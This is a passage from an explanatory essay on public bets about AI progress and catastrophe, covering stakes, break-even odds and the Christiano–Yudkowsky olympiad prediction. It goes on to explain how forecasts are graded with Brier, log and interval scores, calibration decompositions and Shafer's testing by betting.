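All amounts are in August 2026 dollars and rise with consumer prices. At 3% inflation, a fixed $10,000 would be worth only about $8,000 in those dollars by early 2034.

None of the $300,000 at risk is in *escrow*, meaning held by a third party. Requiring escrow would probably have prevented the bet. Suppose Moll could earn 5% a year after inflation on his savings. If he had to leave $40,000 idle for seven and a half years, he would give up about $17,700 in returns for the chance to win $10,000, so he would lose money by betting even if he were certain to be right. Without escrow, each party can keep the money invested but has to trust the other to pay.

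The terms leave two details unsettled. The parties will choose a neutral arbiter only if a dispute arises. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity "he chooses" that works on AI risk, where "he" presumably means MacAskill.

### From the bet back to the belief

The 20% figure assumes that each party cares only about how many dollars he can expect to win. But if output per person jumps by 15% in a year, many people will be richer, and an extra dollar will matter less to them. Let *w* be the value of a dollar in that world, compared with its value in a world of ordinary growth. The fast-growth side breaks even when *p* × 4*w* equals 1 − *p*, which gives

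p = 1 / (1 + 4w)

If *w* is 1, the break-even probability is 20%. It rises to 33% if a dollar is worth half as much after fast growth, and to 50% if a dollar is worth a quarter as much. So a person who thinks fast growth is 25% likely could sensibly turn the bet down.

The same change affects Moll, the sceptic, because he would have to pay the $40,000 in the richer world, where losing it would hurt less. If a dollar there is worth half as much to him too, the bet is attractive to him as long as he puts the chance below 33%. At printed odds of 4:1, the bet would therefore separate people who put the chance above 33% from people who put it below.

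MacAskill's case is less clear, because his winnings would go to charity. Once the economy is growing that fast, it may be too late for a charity to do much about AI risk, or its work may be more urgent. If a dollar were worth twice as much to him in that world, his break-even probability would be only 11%.

Bettors can partly correct for this by using stakes that would grow in a boom. The economist Bryan Caplan did so in a 2023 bet with Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who expects AI to speed up growth enormously. Barnett wins if gross world product, the world's total economic output, rises more than 30% above its previous peak in any year before 2043. If Caplan loses, he owes the value at that time of $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 index in July 2023. If Barnett loses, he owes the value of $500 invested in the same way. Caplan explains in *Explosive Growth Bet* that if Barnett is right,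 $2,000 in ordinary money will be a trivial sum by 2043.

Barnett and Caplan disagree about what would limit growth. Barnett argues that companies can copy software and build chips much faster than people can raise children, so the AI workforce could expand very quickly. Caplan replies that real projects run into hundreds of bottlenecks, and that the political ones, such as building permits, are the hardest to remove. He also asks how world output could "more than double in a year", though Barnett needs only a 30% rise to win. Perhaps Caplan was exaggerating for effect, but if he misread the terms, his bet shows what he thinks about a doubling of output rather than a 30% rise.

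Other complications can move the break-even point. The table applies each separately to the bet of $10,000 against $40,000, using invented figures that may be very different from MacAskill's and Moll's actual finances.

| Assumption | Fast-growth side needs a probability above | Sceptic needs a probability below |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of dollars matters | 20% | 20% |
| A dollar is worth half as much after fast growth | 33% | 33% |
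| Each thinks the other would pay up 80% of the time | 24% | 17% |
| Each stakes a quarter of his wealth and dislikes risk | 29% | 17% |
| Both stakes sit idle for seven and a half years | 29% | No probability is low enough |
| Publicity is worth $2,500 to each | 15% | 25% |

The row on risk uses a standard assumption in economics, that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth as much to them as the last. Someone with $40,000 who takes the fast-growth side ends up with either $80,000 or $30,000, and the possible loss matters more than it would if they counted only dollars. For someone with $10 million, the same stakes are small relative to their wealth, and the break-even probability returns to 20%.

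People are more reluctant to bet if they fear default, dislike risk or don't want their money tied up. If two people bet anyway, they probably disagree by more than the odds require. Publicity has the opposite effect, because a writer might accept a slightly bad bet to show that he is serious or to draw attention to an issue. This matters most when the stakes are small. On Albanie's stake of $25,000, publicity worth $2,500 would lower the break-even probability only to 18%. If he had staked $500, the same publicity would be worth five times his possible loss, and the bet would be almost no evidence of what he believed. A good stake is hard to choose because it has to be small enough that the bettors can ignore the risk, but large enough to outweigh the attention they get.

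### Betting on the end of the world

A person who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if she is right. In January 2017 Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, got round this by having the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if uncontrolled AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

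The bet is effectively a loan that Yudkowsky doesn't have to repay if everyone dies, so although the odds look like 1:1, they don't show that he thought the end of the world by 2030 was at least 50% likely. Caplan (2017) described the deal as mainly a bet that interest rates, after inflation, would stay below about 5.5%, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. His question undermines the usual reading of the bet. If Yudkowsky could borrow from a bank at 3% after inflation, that loan would be cheaper than Caplan's if the world survived, and he would repay neither if it didn't. He should then prefer the bank's loan whatever he thought about AI. Likewise, a saver in Caplan's position should take the deal if it pays more than his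 other investments, which would also be worthless to him if the world ended.

An observer can learn more from the bet if the pessimist can't borrow elsewhere and would spend the money at once. If he values a dollar in 2030 as much as one in 2017, he breaks even at a 50% chance of doom. If he discounts later spending by 2% a year, he breaks even at 35%, and at 5% a year, he breaks even at 6%. An observer who doesn't know how impatient he is can't tell which of these probabilities he believes.

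Yudkowsky warned against reading much into his bet with Caplan that the world would end, writing that it did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against a computer program beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president. Caplan had won every public bet he had made. Yudkowsky proposed the bet partly as a joke, hoping to use Caplan's luck to save the world.

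In 2026 Caplan made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. With less than four years until that date, Colbourn is in effect borrowing at an interest rate of about 20%. A pessimist who discounted later spending by 5% a year would need to put the chance of doom at about 40% to break even, far more than the 6% in the 2017 bet.

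Colbourn had made a larger bet on such terms in 2024, when his opponent gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI and Colbourn promised to repay twice as much if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. Critics said he should have borrowed the money instead. He answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, that his investments might more than double if the world survived, and that he wanted to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. His lack of credit makes the bet better evidence of what he believes, but his hopes for his investments and his wish to make a public point weaken that evidence.

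Default is also hard to prevent in end-of-the-world bets. If the pessimist spends the money, the optimist may never get it back. If the pessimist has to set aside $500 as security, he locks up $500 to receive $250 and is worse off than if he hadn't bet. Ted Sanders, a commenter on the 2017 bet, thought its value depended less on AI than on whether both men, or their estates, would remember it in 2030.

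Caplan complains that he has never met an AI "doomer" who was borrowing heavily to enjoy his last years, which he thinks anyone who took the prospect seriously would obviously do. This seems too strong. Someone who puts the chance of doom within ten years at 20% still has an 80% chance of having to repay the loan with interest. She may also want to keep her savings for a future she is working to protect. Caplan's point is stronger against someone who claims to be 95% sure that the world will end in three years but keeps paying into a pension.

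### What a refusal shows

If a person turns down a bet, her probability may be on the wrong side of the break-even point, but she may also have any of the reasons in the table of assumptions above. She may need the $1,000 for rent, even if someone else would consider it a fair price for making a point in public. She may think the question misses what she meant, or suspect that an opponent who is very keen to bet knows something. Often she is just busy, and negotiating good terms can take more time than the money is worth.

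A forecaster who refuses a bet reveals more if she says what terms she would accept. One blogger put about 60% on the kind of growth depicted in *AI 2027*, and a reader challenged him to bet on it. The blogger offered to bet that US growth would reach 10% in at least one of the next fifteen years, but he would not bet on anything before 2028. When pressed, he said he would put less than 50% on growth of 10% by 2029. The reader took this as proof that he had exaggerated. It might just show that he had never attached dates to his 60% and expected the growth to come much later than in the scenario. Either way, other readers learned more from his counter-offer than they would have from a yes or no.

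Some people object to judging others by whether they will bet on their opinions. A trader's refusal to bet is suspicious because traders bet for a living, but most people don't, and it seems unfair to treat their refusal as an admission of doubt. Bettors do end up arguing over definitions, as critics complain, but these arguments often expose a disagreement that vaguer language had hidden, and it is better to have them before the event than after.

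A record of winning bets is not always impressive. A commenter told Caplan in 2017 that he could bet ten people that the dollar wouldn't collapse before 2030, and he would deserve no credit for winning all ten. Sanders thought Caplan's real skill was finding people who would make bad bets. Caplan's winning run may soon end, because he now thinks Barnett will probably win their earlier bet on whether AI can pass Caplan's exams.

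### Brundage's 91% and Karnofsky's 17%

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's AI, made a bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage therefore breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%.

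If Brundage judged the bet by its expected payout, he was extremely confident, because he needed more than a 91% chance of winning to come out ahead. We can infer almost nothing about Marcus's forecast, because anyone who put Brundage's chances below 91% would have been glad to take Marcus's side. After some readers misunderstood this, Marcus and Brundage added a note asking people not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

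Both men also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so they are betting on who picks the charity. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar does half as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own. If he would have donated the money anyway, losing costs him the equivalent of $10,000 and winning gains him $1,000. The odds are still 10:1, but the stakes are half as large. If he likes both charities equally, only his reputation is at stake.

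The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making "Nobel-caliber" scientific discoveries. Three of them require work good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help. The other seven include writing legal briefs without invented cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Even if AI succeeds at all seven, Brundage still needs one of the first three. A panel of judges will decide, and it may take months to rule.

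An old copy of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, shows that forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance early in 2025. At that probability, his expected loss was about $16,000. But only 54 people had made forecasts, and AI has changed a lot since. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a stronger prediction Marcus made that year, that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Neither man has conceded the bet yet.

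Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, runs until the end of 2044. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. He wins $5,000 if world output in any year is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. If neither happens, Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if the combined probability of the two outcomes is about 17%, but the bet doesn't show how he divides that probability between them. He might give the boom 16% and the collapse 1%, or the reverse.

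A dollar would probably be worth less to him after a boom and more after a collapse, so his true break-even point depends on which he thinks is more likely. He might also have trouble collecting after a collapse. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet resolves, neither has to pay, and a disaster that halved the world economy could easily kill one of them.

The growth bet relies on official statistics, but Karnofsky also wanted to count strange outcomes that statisticians might miss, such as AI systems building huge amounts of equipment in space for their own purposes. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to count such production and to act as judge. Bettors don't usually judge their own bets, but Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely "plausible" that output passed one of the thresholds, which offsets some of the risk of bias.

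### deBoer's seventeen conditions

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a bet that the US economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer complains that betting is now the only way to get people to take scepticism about AI seriously. He wins only if all 17 conditions he listed are true on that date. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, total output must be between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and no occupational category can have lost half its jobs.

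If each of the 17 conditions had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them would hold would be 17% (0.9^17). But traders on the play-money prediction market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, hosted by Manifold, put it at about 61%.

Assuming the conditions are independent is a mistake, because an upheaval big enough to push unemployment above 18% would probably also cut wages, the stock market and household incomes, so the conditions would tend to fail together. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* had a separate price for each condition, ranging from 71% to 92%. Multiplying the 17 prices together, as if the conditions were independent, gives 8%. If every failure came in the same disaster, the chance of all 17 holding would equal the lowest single price, 71%. The market's 61% is much closer to that ceiling than to 8%.

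Another explanation is that many of the single prices are too low. A trader who buys at 92% and waits three years for a near-certain payout of 100% earns less than 3% a year, so he has little reason to correct the price. One commenter thought that nearly all the conditions had less than a one in a thousand chance of failing. If 15 of them are practically certain, only the two with the lowest prices matter, and those prices multiply to 55%, close to 61%.

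The condition about occupations has the lowest odds, at 71%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics groups jobs into both broad and very narrow categories, and deBoer didn't say which he meant. If translators count as a category, he could lose because of software that doesn't affect the rest of the economy. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, thinks this clause may have been rash, but still gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning. Kling isn't a sceptic, and he expects many or all of the conditions to fail within six or eight years, so his odds on a three-year bet don't show that he shares deBoer's view of AI.

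Readers also complained that the limits were so wide that the economy could be in ruins and deBoer could still win. He replied that unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI, and that he had found it hard to choose limits that an ordinary disaster wouldn't break. The wide limits protect him from losing because of a pandemic or a crash, but they also make a win less informative, because AI could have large effects without breaking them. A year of 15% growth followed by two ordinary years would leave output only about 20% higher, well within his range, though the first year would probably break his separate limit of 8% productivity growth in any one year.

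### The bet that Barnett lost

Barnett once took the other side of such bets. In 2022 a post on an online forum claimed a better than 30% chance that dangerous AI was only three to seven years away. He and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was badly overstated and offered to bet against it. They listed seven milestones and predicted that no more than one would happen by a given date. They staked $500 against $500 on a bet ending at the start of 2026, and $500 against $1,500 on another ending at the start of 2030.

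A person can bet on an outcome without expecting it to happen. Barnett and Besiroglu's break-even probability on the longer bet was 25%. Barnett said publicly at the time that he was more likely than not to lose it, but that he still had a positive expected gain.

By November 2022 Barnett thought he would probably lose both bets, and he published a retrospective on the milestones. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists the milestones.

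| Milestone | Barnett's view in the retrospective |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a test of general knowledge | The trend pointed to higher scores within a few years |
| A training run with 10^30 calculations or $1 billion of hardware | Computing power was on course to reach this |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on hard programming problems in the APPS test | Incorrect programs could pass |
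| A gold medal in an AI version of the mathematical olympiad | Probably easier than he had thought |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away as fast as a person | He still thought he was right |
| Tesla cars that make under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not a very long distance for human drivers |

He was shocked by how badly he had reasoned about nearly all of them. For example, he had relied on other people's descriptions of the MATH problems, and when he downloaded them he found many were simple. He conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the earlier deadline, because he thought even a win would now be a technicality. Besiroglu conceded that December. About three years after the bet, a reader noted that AI had met all the benchmark and maths milestones but not the robot and car ones.

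Losing the bet led Barnett to move his median date for AI that would score very highly in college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and for AI that would radically transform human life from about 2070 to 2047. One reader thought this was far too late. Barnett had offered the bet to test the claim that dangerous AI was three to seven years away, so the reader thought he should accept the claim now that he had lost. Barnett replied that software could become very impressive long before it transformed human life, because regulation or a war could delay the transformation.

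Barnett seems right that losing didn't commit him to the claim. Suppose the rival view, that dangerous AI was near, implied a 95% chance that at least two milestones would be reached by 2026. In 2022 Barnett may have thought the chance was only 30% under his own view, in which case losing would favour the rival view by about three to one. But if he had studied the tests and the trends, he might have seen that the chance was 80% even under forecasts of slower progress like his. Losing would then favour the rival view by only 1.2 to one. Winning would have been much stronger evidence, favouring Barnett's view by four to one, because it had a 20% chance under his view and a 5% chance under the rival view.

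## Scoring rules and calibration

MacAskill's bet on fast growth showed only that he put the chance above 20%. If he had published his probability, we could grade it with a *scoring rule*. This is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score, so it also lets us compare people who never agreed to bet.

Forecasters mostly use two such rules. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who said 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The *log score*, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero. In base 2, where the unit is the *bit*, someone who said 70% scores −0.51 bits if the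 event happens and −1.74 bits if it doesn't. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

Brier scores from different sources may not be comparable, because Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, while a common version for yes-or-no questions counts only one. The original formula counts the same error twice on these questions, so a person who always says 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, use the doubled version, as did the large American intelligence tournament whose data they analyse.

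### Why it pays to be honest

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*. Her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pq + q², which is the same as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast she states. The first is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so she gets the best expected score only by stating what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property *proper*. The log score is also proper. Its expected value is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), and the slope is zero only where p/q equals (1 − p)/(1 − q), which means *q* equals *p*.

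Some rules that look fair fail this test. Suppose a website awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If she believes an event is 60% likely and says so, she can expect to earn 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 points on average. If she says 100%, she can expect 0.6, so she has a reason to exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that this rule has intuitive appeal but isn't proper.

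Even a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in forecasters who want the best average score. If a hundred people compete and only the winner gets a prize, a forecaster may have a better chance of winning by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe.

### Confident mistakes

The two rules differ most when someone is confident and wrong.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score (bits) |
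|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| 10% | 0.81 | −3.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −10.0 |
| 0% | 1 | minus infinity |

A forecaster who gave 0.1% to an event that then happened gets a Brier score about 23% worse than one who gave it 10%, but a log score three times as bad. If she gave it 0%, her log score is infinitely bad and later successes can't offset it, so a site that uses log scoring has to stop people from entering 0% or 100%.

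The better rule depends on the decisions the forecasts are for. A result by the statistician Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery describe, makes this connection exact. Suppose a dealer sells de Finetti's $1 tickets at every price from nothing to $1, and the forecaster buys all those that cost less than her probability. If the event happens, her regret is the profit she missed on the tickets she turned down. If it doesn't, her regret is the money she spent on the tickets she bought. When the dealer offers equally many tickets at every price, her regret is half her Brier score. When the number offered at each price is proportional to 1/(price × (1 − price)), which puts far more tickets near zero and $1, her regret is her log score with the sign reversed.

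The log score therefore suits people who have to decide about small risks. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, her expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.00008. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about people who exaggerate tiny risks is partly about differences of this size. But their estimate of many millions of forecasts assumed that the two people answered different questions. If both answer the same 450 independent questions and none of the disasters happens, the person who always said 0.1% gave that result nearly 60 times as high a probability as the person who always said 1%. Nobody has a list of 450 settled questions about rare AI disasters, but comparing people on the same questions helps a great deal.

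### Scoring a range

Counting hits is a poor way to score ranges for quantities, because "between zero and infinity" never misses. Gneiting and Raftery recommend an *interval score*. For a 90% range it amounts to the width of the range, plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, with lower scores better. (The 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss.)

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned a combined $30.4 billion in 2025. A forecast range of $10 billion to $40 billion would score 30. A range of $14 billion to $20 billion would score 214, with 6 for its width and 208 for missing by $10.4 billion. A cautious range of zero to $100 billion would score 100.

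Checking the hit rate and the average width separately can make a worse method look better. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods for making 95% ranges, and all three caught the true value about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges on average still had a worse interval score than the standard one. It kept its average width down by shrinking its range to a single point when the quantity was hardest to predict.

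An interval score in dollars or hours gives most weight to the largest quantities. For something that grows exponentially, such as METR's time horizon, it makes more sense to score the logarithm, so that an error of a factor of two counts the same at one hour as at a hundred. If a forecaster gives probabilities for every possible value, a grader can use the *continuous ranked probability score*, which adds up her Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the figure be below *x*?"

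### The olympiad prediction

In November 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a question they disagreed on that would resolve soon. They chose whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published in February 2022, Christiano put the probability at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They staked no money, only their reputations for good judgement.

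The difference between their log scores shows how much credit each could gain.

| Outcome | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | log₂(0.16 / 0.08) | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | log₂(0.92 / 0.84) | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

The difference between two log scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. One bit means that Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability Christiano did, while 0.13 bits means a ratio of only 1.1 to one. The uneven credit is fair because both men expected no gold, and Christiano would have deserved little praise for being slightly more sure of it. By his own probability, each man expected to lead by only 0.04 or 0.05 bits.

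Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit if an AI won a gold medal, and suggested that he state a higher probability in advance. At 30%, Yudkowsky would have gained 1.9 bits if an AI won gold and lost 0.39 bits if none did.

Christiano also wrote down how he would revise his forecasts if an AI won gold. He would raise his probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden leap in AI's abilities from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first change takes the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating a gold medal as twice as likely if AI transforms the world by 2040 as if it doesn't. With the same figures, four years without a gold medal should have lowered his 25% only to about 24%. He would revise less if an AI won in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problem.

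In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems. OpenAI's model scored 35 out of 42 points, just enough for gold, according to the company's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Shortly before, traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had put the chance at 45%. The market resolved as yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

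The deadline could easily have caused a dispute, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before that summer's contest. Shortly before the result, Christiano posted detailed rules on the market's page. For example, the AI had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours, and a company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best. He added that he would probably have said 10% if companies had until December to try the 2025 problems. Yudkowsky would then have gained 0.68 bits, about a third of a bit less. The models succeeded in July, so nobody had to choose between the two deadlines.

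The wording differed more in the market *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, where a gold medal counted only if one of two prize contests recognised it. One, the IMO Grand Challenge, required the winning AI to be open source, a condition that Yudkowsky had called foolish and excluded in 2021. Some traders there paid 0.1 cents for a yes share, which suggests they thought it had almost no chance of paying out.

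### What the medal showed

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal revealed little about AI's new abilities because the mix of problems was unlucky. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is brutal. A typical contest has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025, five problems rated 25 or less, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth rated 50. The models solved all but the hardest problem.

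AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the American olympiad, and its AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The 2025 result could only show that AI's ability lay somewhere between "medium" and "brutal". Epoch did see progress in reliability, since the models produced five proofs without a logical gap with a single submission.

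Yudkowsky still earned his bit, because both men were forecasting whether an AI would win a medal, and each had to allow for luck in which problems came up. Christiano had even thought that a fairly traditional theorem-proving program might win in a year when the problems suited it. But Epoch's argument limits what the medal implies about 2040. An AI had won in one year without solving the hardest problem, and Christiano had said he would revise less in that case. He had put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem in one of the four years. Yudkowsky never gave a number for that, so their forecasts on it can't be compared.

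It is also unclear how much one bit should change opinions of the two men. Christiano first wrote that people who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter thought 1.05 times was more reasonable, and Christiano largely agreed, because the prediction compared a few hours' thought by each of them and was an imperfect test of their wider views. That seems right. In 2025 he explained that he had started with much lower probabilities, raised them after looking at real olympiad problems, and probably stopped too low because he wanted to be consistent. He also said that AI's progress in maths had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. So his 8% was partly a mistake and partly a reasonable estimate for an unlikely event that happened.

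### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is *calibrated* if her stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. She can manage this without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into parts that keep the two abilities separate:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

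*Uncertainty* is the score of someone who always states the *base rate*, the share of all the events that happened. If the base rate is *b*, this score is b(1 − b). To find the *miscalibration*, a grader groups the forecasts by stated probability and averages the squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events in that group happened. *Discrimination* is the average squared gap between the groups' frequencies and the base rate. Murphy called miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution".

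Suppose 100 questions about AI have resolved, and 30 of the events happened. Ann gave every event a 30% chance. Ben gave 10% to 60 of the events, of which six happened, and 60% to the other 40, of which 24 happened. Cara sorted the events into the same two groups as Ben but gave them 5% and 90%.

| | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
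| Ben | 0.21 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Cara | 0.21 | 0.0375 | 0.06 | 0.1875 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the 100 events to prepare for. Cara is badly overconfident and still scores better than Ann. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can repair poor calibration but can't supply discrimination. Someone who knows Cara's record can read her 90% as 60% and her 5% as 10%, which gives Ben's forecasts. No such correction would improve Ann's forecasts. But correcting Cara's forecasts this way assumes that her next hundred questions will be like her last hundred, and in AI they may not be.

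Ann also had an advantage that nobody forecasting AI has, because she knew beforehand that 30 of the 100 events would happen.

Murphy designed his method for questions of a single kind, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Merkle and Hartman explain that a mixture of topics has no natural base rate, because the rate depends on how someone happened to word the questions. For example, reversing a random half of Ann's 100 questions would turn "Will a model pass this test?" into "Will every model fail this test?" Ann would then say 70% for the reversed questions, and about 70% of them would come true. The base rate would rise to 50% and the uncertainty to 0.25. Her discrimination would rise from zero to 0.04, even though her Brier score would still be 0.21 and she would know no more about AI than before. Merkle and Hartman suggest averaging the results over the possible ways of labelling the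 answers.

Brier scores can also mislead, because they depend on how hard the questions are. A person who says 5% for every event in a set where 5% happen scores 0.0475, much better than Ben's 0.15, without having to tell likelier events from less likely ones. Two forecasters' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions at about the same time.

### How many questions a verdict needs

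Even when two forecasters answer the same questions, the worse one can be ahead for a long time. Suppose each event in a set has a true chance of 80%, and one forecaster always says 80% while the other always says 60%.

| | Says 80% | Says 60% | Lead of the better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (80% of the time) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Event doesn't happen (20%) | 0.64 | 0.36 | −0.28 |

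The better forecaster leads by 0.12 on 80% of questions and trails by 0.28 on the other 20%, for an average lead of 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.04 per question. The lead has a standard deviation of 0.16 across questions, so over *n* independent questions the standard error of the average lead is 0.16/√n. At 64 questions this is 0.02, which makes the expected lead two standard errors, the usual minimum for a result that luck would seldom produce.

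After ten questions, there is a 12% chance that the worse forecaster is ahead and a 20% chance of an exact tie. Even with 64 questions, the better forecaster's expected lead is only two standard errors, and the actual lead will fall short of that about half the time. A grader needs 144 questions for about an 84% chance that the lead reaches two standard errors.

The number of questions needed rises quickly as the forecasters' probabilities get closer. If the second forecaster says 70%, it takes 256 questions for the expected lead to reach two standard errors, and if she says 75%, it takes 1,024. In general, halving the gap between their probabilities quadruples the number of questions. Most disagreements about AI involve far fewer questions. The AI Futures Project averaged results from 15 numerical predictions in its first grade of *AI 2027*, and Christiano and Yudkowsky had one.

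### When one surprise settles many questions

These numbers are calculated as if the questions were independent, but questions about AI usually aren't. When companies learned to build reasoning models, scores in maths, programming and science all jumped. A forecaster who hadn't expected this advance would have given forecasts that were too low in all three subjects, for a single reason. Counting the three results separately would exaggerate how bad her judgement was, or the skill of someone who had guessed that the advance was coming.

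*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses predictions its author made in January about the rest of the year. By early March, the forecast for METR's 50% time horizon already looked too low. The author had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, the author decided that this prediction had failed too, though that was less clear on a closer look. Both apparent misses came from expecting slower progress than there was.

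A forecaster's general view of AI can link her answers too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. Most of their answers will look good or bad together, depending on whether progress that year is fast or slow.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the leads on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions are worth only

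n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, the 64 questions are worth 39. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about nine, and no number of questions is ever worth more than ten. At that point, it is no use asking about another 50 benchmarks in the same year. A grader would learn more from questions about court cases, electricity supply or company profits, where other surprises matter, or from waiting for several more years of results.

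### Testing by betting

In *Testing by betting*, the statistician Glenn Shafer (2021) describes a way to test a forecaster without choosing the number of questions in advance. In his weather example, a critic starts with $1, which can be imaginary, and bets against the forecaster at the forecaster's own probabilities. The critic must place each bet before the outcome and can never risk more than the money they have. If the $1 grows to $1,000 after a year or two, that is convincing evidence against the forecaster.

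Suppose the forecaster keeps saying 60% and the critic thinks the chance is 80%. At the forecaster's probabilities, a ticket that pays $1 costs 60 cents on yes and 40 cents on no. On each question, the critic spends 80% of his money on yes and 20% on no. His money is multiplied by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, if the event happens, and by 0.2/0.4, or 1/2, if it doesn't. These factors are the likelihood ratios between the critic's probability and the forecaster's, so multiplying them gives the total evidence. If the critic starts with $1, he has $2.50 after ten questions with eight events, and $287 after 64 questions with 51 events.

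Shafer suggests that multiplying the money by five might merit attention, while multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. If the forecaster's probabilities are correct, every bet has an expected gain of zero, so a critic who starts with $1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. This limit holds no matter when he stops, which is useful for judging AI forecasts because results arrive irregularly and people check the score as they go.

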